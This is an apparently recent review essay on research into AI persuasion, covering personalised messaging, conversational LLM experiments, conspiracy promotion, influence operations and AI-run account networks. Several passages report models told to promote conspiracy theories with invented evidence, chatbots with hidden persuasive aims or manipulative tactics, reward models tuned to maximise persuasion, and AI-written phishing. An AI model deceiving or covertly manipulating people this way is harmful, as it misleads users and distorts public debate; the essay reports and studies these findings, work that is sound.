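Donations of real money, even small ones, test persuasion better than ratings do. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave participants a 10-cent bonus to keep or share among six cancer charities, each with its own post. Some posts were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were written for a very different person. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts attracted 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

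The second experiment reused the LLM's posts from the first but had new human writers, who were asked to write for people like themselves. That may explain the gain, but the data can't confirm it. Readers rated the LLM's tailored and generic posts almost identically (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7).

### Memory, heartbeats and other richer data

A chatbot that remembers its users can draw on much more information than an advertiser's list contains. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long survey, and a third had neither. People felt closer to all three as the days passed, and personalisation made no detectable difference to this. On the first day, they were less inclined to take advice from the two personalised versions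 than from the third. The instructions to personalise given to the version with memory may have put people off. It had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so being known too well can't fully explain their reluctance.

The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster when the chatbot had memory. That could matter later, since a manipulator would need those details, but the study didn't test attempts to change anyone's political views.

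Sensors could supply data that people never choose to share. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot about opinions they held. In some conversations, the headset secretly passed their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 in those conversations and 2.33 in the others. Across the whole study, which included conversations after the researchers revealed the sensing, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

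The effect was large, but the study was very small. The chatbot with sensor data also had extra instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it asked fewer questions. Giving a chatbot the same instructions but someone else's heartbeat data would show whether the person's own data made the difference. Smartwatches already record heart rate, so the experiment is worth repeating with more people.

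### Why the LLM studies disagree

| Study | What the LLM knew | Comparison | Result of personalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, 2024, strictest test | Personality or moral values | Message for another type of person | Higher ratings, no significant change in money offered |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine demographic and political facts | Generic message | No significant change in opinions |
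| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | GPT-4 without them | Uncertain, not significant |
| Caffier and colleagues | Four demographic and political facts | Generic post | No gain, then a small gain in donations |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Survey answers or earlier chats | Chatbot without them | No detectable change in closeness |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Chatbot without them | Higher ratings, more movement of opinion |

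Much of the disagreement about whether personalisation works comes from what personalised messages are compared with. A matched message can easily beat a mismatched one, because a bad match makes a message less persuasive. But a campaign would realistically send its best generic message instead, and personalisation usually improves little on that. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, a pair of 2025 experiments, found that AI messages shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but found no evidence that microtargeted messages beat a single generic one. Much larger experiments with conversational AI by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 found that personalisation had only a small effect.

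The outcome measured also matters, since ratings change more readily than opinions or spending. The type of data may matter too, but nobody has yet compared demographic facts, psychological profiles and body signals in one large experiment. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that personalised texts by GPT-4 did no better than neutral texts. However, the study included no generic GPT-4 texts, so it can't isolate the effect of personalisation.

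Personal details may help more with deception than with argument. A fake message from a bank is more believable if it names the recipient's branch. In 2024, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. When an AI had researched the recipients online and written the emails, 54% clicked the link, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The AI's emails may also have been better written, so the personal details may not explain the whole gap.

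### Votes and voters

In an experiment on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a reminder to vote at the top of their feeds, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had pressed it. About 600,000 others saw the same reminder without the pictures, and a similar number saw no reminder. Robert Bond and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to public voting records and found that turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those shown the pictures than among those shown no reminder. The reminder without pictures had no detectable effect.

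The researchers estimated that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 more through friends of the people who saw it. The second figure is less certain because it depends on tracing influence through friendships. Personal data did help here, by showing people what their friends had done rather than by changing the argument. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain later pointed out that a platform could show such a reminder only to supporters of the party it favoured. Those users would see an innocent message, and nobody outside the company could easily tell that others hadn't received it.

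Even well-funded advertising has had modest effects. In a 2020 trial, a campaign spent $8.9 million over eight months showing anti-Trump and pro-Biden advertisements on social media to voters in five closely contested states. The trial covered 2 million people, including a control group. The advertisements didn't change turnout on average. They raised it by an estimated 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by an estimated 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. Taken alone, the decrease could easily be due to chance. Because ballots are secret, the trial couldn't show whether anyone switched sides.

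Before the same election, Allcott and colleagues hid political advertisements from some users for six weeks in a study of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They also detected no effect on turnout, knowledge, polarisation or views of the candidates. Most presidential advertisements had gone to the party's own supporters, often to ask for money, so hiding them may have removed little persuasion. The experiment also can't show how advertisements affect local races, where voters know less about the candidates.

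### Notifications and text messages

Notifications are more specific to phones than advertisements or messages are. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, tracked about 200 young people's phones for a 2023 report and found that the median user got 237 notifications a day. In 2018, Facebook engineers described using reinforcement learning to decide whether to send a notification, with rewards for the activity that followed and a penalty for sending too many. Such a system can learn when each person is most likely to return to the app, which may also be when they are bored or lonely.

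Messages to phones can change simple behaviour. In a trial with almost 690,000 pharmacy customers, Katherine Milkman and colleagues found that text reminders raised the flu vaccination rate by about 2 percentage points from a baseline of 29.4%. The most effective messages told patients that a vaccine was waiting for them, and were not tailored to personality.

The effect of repeated prompts can wear off. Predrag Klasnja and colleagues tested this in 2019 with HeartSteps, an app that suggested short bursts of activity to 44 adults. Up to five times a day, the software decided at random whether to send a suggestion, so the researchers could compare the same person at moments with and without one. A suggestion increased steps over the next half hour by about 14% on average, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The effect shrank over the six weeks of the study.

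The timing of notifications also affects mood. In a two-week experiment in India with 237 people, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues delivered some participants' notifications in three batches a day. These participants felt less stressed and more in control than people who received notifications as usual. Participants who received no notifications benefited little and felt more anxious about missing something.

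There is very little evidence that notifications change beliefs. Most experiments measure app use, attention, mood or a single action such as getting vaccinated. One of the few on news alerts, by Natalie Stroud and colleagues in 2020, measured how much people used the news and learned from it, but not their opinions. Alerts could plausibly mislead people, because many read only the headline on the locked screen. In early 2025 Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications after they attributed false claims to the BBC, including that the darts player Luke Littler had won a world championship final he hadn't yet played.

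## How far AI models can persuade people in conversation

A chatbot can respond when someone disagrees with it, unlike an advertisement or a notification. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. In one experiment, a 200-word political message by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, moved people's opinions by 6.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did.

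Participants first rated how far they agreed with a political statement. They then chatted for an average of nine minutes with an LLM instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the second ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of ten points means that average agreement was ten points higher than in the control group, not that one person in ten changed sides.

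### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, can have a larger effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size.

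Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Training them to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made no detectable difference, but using a reward model did make them more persuasive. The reward model was a second AI model that had learned from more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. A social media feed ranks posts in much the same way, but this system ranked newly written replies by how much they were predicted to change the user's mind.

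Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The reward model raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-source model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot may therefore not need a leading company's model or have to get past its safeguards. The reward model added only 0.6 points to the commercial models, perhaps because the drafts it chose from were so alike.

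Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence also increased its persuasive effect, to 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, were less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Personalisation added only 0.4 points.

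The most persuasive conversations usually contained the most checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions tested.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to an LLM whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who started out opposed by 26.1 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with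 16% in a typical version.

Telling a Llama model to make up information slightly increased its share of inaccurate claims but didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. A likelier explanation for the inaccuracies is that a model that has to produce dozens of facts soon runs out of accurate ones.

Inaccuracy didn't seem to make the models less persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People whose partner made more false claims were also hardly more likely to think that it had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

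A chatbot that makes 25 claims in nine minutes gives people many reasons but little chance to inspect them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, treats the chance to inspect reasons as part of what separates persuasion from manipulation. If many of the claims are false, the conversation can look like rational persuasion but work more like deception.

### Correcting false beliefs and spreading them

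The best-known evidence that AI persuasion can do good comes from a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain why they found it convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged all but one true.

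Later experiments found similar effects on politically charged beliefs. For *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed there was fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Conversations with an AI fact-checker reduced their confidence in this belief, and those with the strongest beliefs changed most. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that such conversations can also affect how people interpret later events. People who had discussed the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump with a debunking AI were less likely to think that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden.

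The same method can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An LLM then argued either for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. In another experiment, the ordinary version of GPT-4o was just as willing to argue for conspiracy theories and about as good at it. In both experiments, people thought the arguments for the theory were stronger and contained more new information.

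Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. In 15% of conversations it stopped arguing for the theory. In the rest, it still persuaded some people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out context. Fact-checkers would find this hard to catch because each statement is correct.

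The final experiment used newer models and gave them permission to invent evidence. These are the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

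GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead. A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly refuses this task, but three of the four companies had not done so.

Conversations promoting a conspiracy theory also had less effect than debunking conversations on what people were willing to say in public. After a debunking conversation, the share of participants who said they would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. Conversations promoting a theory raised that share by less than 9 points with every model, and these increases could have been due to chance. The posts were hypothetical because having people publish false claims would have been unethical.

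### Voters and campaign advertisements

Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots talk with voters about real candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in 2024 and 2025. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

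That comparison relied on advertisements tested in earlier studies, with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared advertisements and AI conversations more directly in two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. In one, they randomly assigned some people to watch a campaign video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The video raised support for the policy by 14 percentage points, while conversations with the four models in that experiment raised it by 20 points on average.

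The video lasted at most a minute, while a typical conversation included 614 words from the chatbot plus the participant's replies. The result shows that a conversation persuades more than a short video, but not that it persuades more per minute of a voter's attention. A campaign can also show a video to people who would never agree to a conversation.

Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and Grok was generally the least. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to concentrate on facts as Hackenburg and colleagues, but found no overall benefit. With the instruction, the effect in the second experiment rose from 17 to 20 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 10 to 14 for Grok 4, but fell from 20 to 11 for GPT-5. The gains could easily be due to chance. The drop for GPT-5 is more convincing because an earlier GPT model also did worse with the instruction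 in the first experiment.

GPT-5 may have done well without the instruction because it often urged people to act, for example by calling their state representative. Conversations with more of these appeals changed opinions more. But the model may have made the appeals mainly to people who were already changing their minds, so the appeals may not have caused the change.

### Debaters and canvassers

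In a study by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI models against ordinary members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and a group of professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000.

The AI models were more persuasive than every group, leading ordinary people by 8.2 points, the tournament winners by 5.6, the debaters by 4.6 and the canvassers by 5.9. The debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

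The advantage came mainly from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An AI would presumably also lose much of its advantage in text messages, where a 300-word reply would look odd.

### From opinions to actions

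Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI models could get people to act on a cause, which takes more effort than agreeing with it. The models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions by entering their name and email address on another website. The two experiments involved 14,779 UK adults and covered causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

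The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Mixing all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while signing increased mostly among those who did. An AI could therefore have a large effect on political activity by mobilising supporters, and studies that measure only opinions would miss it.

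Conversations can also affect small charitable donations. In the last of the experiments with canvassers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. Neither had a detectable effect when participants made another decision about donating four and a half months later.

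### Manipulative tactics

Most of these studies don't separate persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to separate the two in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden aim, such as turning a person against a policy. They explicitly told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as frightening people or making them feel guilty. They gave the other version the same aim without those instructions and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group of participants read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the AI.

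Participants also had chances to act on their views. Those discussing policy could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. Others could invest a bonus, or give some of it up for a trial of a food supplement. They thought they were committing real money, although the researchers had invented the groups, investment funds and supplements. The results varied by subject:

| Subject | Beliefs, compared with reading cards | Actions, compared with reading cards |
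|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions strengthened and reversed more opinions | More people agreed to sign; no detectable change in donations |
| Finance | Both versions strengthened and reversed more opinions | More people invested their bonus; no detectable change in requests for financial advice |
| Health | The version told to manipulate reversed more preferences; the other strengthened fewer | No detectable change |

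The AI may have done worst on health partly because safety training made it repetitive on the subject, and partly because the health cards, written as reviews by other users, were unusually persuasive. Results also differed between countries. People in India, for example, were more likely to commit money on health and policy, even though the conversations strengthened their beliefs less often.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the version given only the hidden aim. The two versions were still about equally persuasive on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and attacks on other groups of people with more. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear because someone is already resisting.

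### From a paid study to an ordinary phone

People in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid for their attention. Nobody argued the other side, and most of the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. Few conversations on a phone meet all of these conditions.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot for phones and computers that worked much like ChatGPT, and had people use it for a month. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to different versions for eight weeks. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which an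 AI openly tried to change their mind about the policy.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. These effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

The hidden version had few chances to persuade users. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the app. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose interests gave the chatbot more opportunities to mention basic income had more than twice as many conversations in which it came up, but were no more persuaded.

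Part of the gap between the two effects also comes from timing. Researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas many of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make its hidden argument in the previous 24 hours, the effect of the hidden arguments was 0.099 SD, less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

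The underlying models do not explain the weak effect, since one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, moved opinions on basic income by 0.8 SD in a separate test with an open conversation. A similar hidden instruction about social media also had more effect when the researchers paid people to discuss that subject. It moved opinions by 0.17 SD, of which 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.

Users with the hidden version were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might have more influence but would also risk losing more users. But Velez and colleagues tested only a cautious instruction on one subject. They didn't train the models to persuade or give them slanted sources, and a determined company could do both.

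The large effects in other experiments also fade. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. An AI would therefore have to talk to people repeatedly, or shortly before they voted, to keep most of its influence.

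Hearing opposing arguments can undo the effect much sooner. In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, people talked with an AI that promoted a conspiracy theory. They then learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. They ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. An ordinary opponent would probably have less success, since few people hear a correction immediately and from a source that admits to having misled them.

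People may also resist persuasion better if they know about the attempt in advance. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning before the conversation. Participants in most studies knew they were talking to an AI, but University of Zurich researchers tested AI-written comments on Reddit users without telling them.

Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence that AI persuasion has had an effect outside such studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. This is a reason to doubt that AI persuasion has already transformed politics. But effects of a point or two would be hard to detect in an election result, and conversations with chatbots are private.

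A chatbot has the best opportunity to persuade when users bring up politics themselves. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. But so many people use chatbots that even these small shares can amount to many conversations. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that millions of Americans turned to AI for election information before the November midterms, and that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates.

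CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes American campaigns experimenting with AI that starts text conversations with voters, mostly to hear their views but sometimes to persuade them. The AI can contact far more people than a team of volunteers could, but it can converse only with those who reply.

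## Networks of AI-run accounts

A network of AI-run accounts, or AI swarm, can look like hundreds of independent people who happen to agree, whereas a campaign's chatbot is a single source no matter how many voters it texts. A swarm's influence would come partly from how many people seem to hold a view and partly from the arguments they give. Investigators have caught many propaganda groups using AI, but most of them still rely heavily on people. There is very little evidence on how many people's views these groups have changed.

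### From copied slogans to separate characters

Older automated accounts, or bots, mostly repeated the same text, often at the same time. Networks run by people were more convincing but needed a large staff. The best-known was Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose employees posed as Americans on Twitter before the 2016 presidential election. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) notes that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The agency also wanted to spread distrust, so these findings don't show that it failed completely.

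The article in *Science* argues that AI removes many of the limits on such networks. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-run accounts that keep the same identities over time and remember earlier exchanges. The accounts share a goal but vary what they write, adapt to people's responses, and can work on several platforms with little human supervision. For example, an older botnet opposing a new bus lane might post one slogan 500 times. In a swarm, an account posing as a shopkeeper might worry about deliveries while one posing as a parent asks about the school run, and each could continue a conversation from the week before.

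Schroeder and colleagues distinguish possible harms from what researchers have already documented. They argue from existing research rather than from an experiment with a swarm.

### How a false majority could spread

Suppose 40 residents comment online about a bus lane, 24 in favour and 16 against. If one operator adds 20 fake accounts that oppose it, the discussion shows 36 accounts against and 24 in favour. Support then appears to be 40%, when it is 60% among the residents who commented.

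Some residents may then change what they say or think. One reason is that people often avoid disagreeing with a group they belong to. Another is that agreement between independent people is real evidence. For example, a reader might think that a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that each commenter is right 60% of the time. If ten commenters judge independently and all support the claim, the odds that it is true rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If one person wrote all ten comments, they count as a single opinion, and the odds are only 1.5 to 1. A swarm exploits this difference by hiding that its accounts are not independent.

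The false majority could then become partly real, because supporters of the bus lane might stop commenting and people with no opinion might repeat what they take to be the general view. Schroeder and colleagues expect the illusion to be especially convincing if the fake accounts appear to come from groups that normally disagree.

A swarm could also do harm without persuading anyone. It could drive a journalist or politician off a platform with thousands of abusive messages that look like spontaneous public anger. Once people know such networks exist, they may dismiss real opponents as bots, so even a network that is exposed can increase distrust.

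### Do people follow an apparent majority?

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants' answers followed the group. When one actor gave the right answer, these errors fell by about three quarters. People also conformed less when they could answer in private, so some of them had been hiding their disagreement. A network of AI-run accounts might similarly change what people post more than what they believe, and one visible dissenter could weaken its effect considerably.

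In a study published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested a weaker signal on a real news website. From about 100,000 comments, they picked some at random and gave each a single positive vote as soon as it appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote for such a comment, and the final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average. A false negative vote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it. The experiment is good evidence that a small artificial signal can build on itself, but it measured ratings of comments, not opinions on the subjects discussed.

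Beliefs about the majority can affect important decisions too. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true level of support, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%. A false majority of strangers online might have less influence, because these men received accurate information from a source they had reason to trust.

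A 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues is often cited as evidence of a tipping point. Small groups first agreed on a name for a person in a photograph, and the researchers then added people who insisted on a different name. The group switched when these people made up about a quarter of it. But participants earned money by matching each other's answers and had no reason to care which name won. People have much stronger reasons to keep their political views.

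In the experiment closest to a swarm, Tianqi Song and colleagues (2024) had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or a group of them, keeping the content of the conversation the same. People felt more pressure from the group and moved further towards its position. They knew they were talking to AI, so the effect might be larger with accounts they believed were human. None of these experiments tested whether a hidden network can change political opinions over weeks or months.

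### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used LLMs to write almost 1,800 comments there, and posted them from accounts that posed as people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards.

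According to the researchers' draft summary, the AI's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as those of ordinary users. For some comments, the researchers had first used an LLM to guess the poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts, but this hardly improved the results. They also reported that no users had voiced suspicion that an AI wrote the comments, although Reddit's own systems had restricted some of the accounts.

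The moderators made a formal complaint, Reddit threatened legal action, and the university gave the lead researcher a warning. The researchers decided not to publish the study, so outsiders can't properly check its results.

A delta records that someone said they had changed their mind, which is evidence that most investigations of fake accounts lack. But people on this forum have asked for counterarguments, and some may award deltas out of politeness. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. The experiment suggests that AI can pass as human and persuade people in such a forum, but the accounts argued individually, so it does not show whether AI can create a false majority.

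### Operations that AI companies and Meta have caught

Investigators can count the posts a network produced and estimate how many people saw them. To find out whether the posts changed opinions, they would have to survey both people who saw them and similar people who didn't. None of the operations in this table has such survey data.

| Operation | Output | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial network using Claude, described by Anthropic in 2025 | More than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, with Claude also deciding when they should like, share or comment | Interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing went viral |
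| Network aimed at Romania, removed by Meta in early 2025 | 658 Facebook accounts, plus pages and comments | Most comments got no response from real users |
| Russian fake think tank, described by OpenAI in August 2026 | Social media posts, copied academic work and an index that ranked countries' "sovereignty" | Relatively small audiences |
| Russian operation in Latin America, described by OpenAI in October 2026 | Fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings | Some claims spread enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials |
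| Iranian fake journalists, described by OpenAI in October 2026 | Nearly 100 articles, plus batches of comments | Comments got little attention; one outlet that ran the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers |

The network described by Anthropic comes closest to a swarm, because the AI chose some of the accounts' actions as well as writing their posts. The more recent operations were mostly less automated. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The Russian operation recruited real people in Latin America, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front"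 Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Such reports are poor evidence of success because their writers have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

OpenAI placed this campaign in Category 5, the highest level it had yet assigned to an operation it disrupted. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. A high category shows that a campaign spread unusually far, but not that people believed its claims. The influence of the Iranian articles is also uncertain, because an outlet with 2 million followers may have had only a few hundred readers for any one article.

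AI has also helped propagandists plan. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian state propagandists using Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. DiResta thinks AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, though its effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

Some operations join existing debates. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI calls the debate legitimate, but it depends on data centres and so has an interest in how people see their critics. The fake comments have no bearing on whether real residents' complaints are justified.

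These reports cover only what the companies noticed on their own services, so the networks that are best at avoiding detection are the least likely to appear in them. After the major elections of 2024, Meta said that AI-made content had been less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified. That suggests AI fakes did not flood its platforms that year, but fact-checkers could easily miss AI-written comments that looked ordinary.

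### The GoLaxy documents

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University drew attention to about 400 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state. The documents describe a system that monitors social media, profiles individuals and generates tailored propaganda through artificial personas. They also indicate that the company had been active in Hong Kong and Taiwan and had collected information on at least 117 members of the US Congress.

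GoLaxy denied running a bot network or making psychological profiles. The documents are evidence of what the company was building and wanted to sell, but they include no independent measurement of how many people its posts reached or persuaded. Cambridge Analytica's sales claims are a good reason not to rely on a company's own description of what it can do. The researchers had no evidence that GoLaxy had used the system in a campaign aimed at Americans.

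### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned heavily on TikTok. On 6 December, two days before the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

The court acted after the government declassified intelligence documents. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had promoted Georgescu, most of which became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one supporter's payments of about $381,000 to TikTok users. The documents mentioned Russian campaigns against Romania but included little public proof that Russia had organised this one. Russia and Georgescu denied it.

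The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that tax investigators had traced the funding of one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The influencers' videos described an ideal president without naming anyone, and it remains disputed how the campaign came to help Georgescu. The public evidence concerned coordinated accounts and paid influencers, and little of it showed that AI ran the accounts.

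Georgescu reached a large audience on TikTok, but nobody has established how much of that audience came from coordinated accounts, or how many votes those accounts won him. Many people may have watched the videos because they already liked his message. The authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election in May 2025, but his ally George Simion won 41% of the vote in the first round before losing the second. That suggests real demand for this kind of politics, although the first campaign and the annulment may have increased it. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone, and noted how hard it is to prove that online campaigning affected the result.

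### The 2026 US midterms

Russian groups were the most visible foreign propagandists before the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026. One network, known as Matryoshka or Operation Overload, posted AI-made videos of celebrities such as Robert De Niro and Cher attacking Democrats. Some videos imitated reports by CNN, the BBC and other news organisations. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) reports that the videos targeted Democrats in at least nine Senate races, and that US officials considered the campaign less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones.

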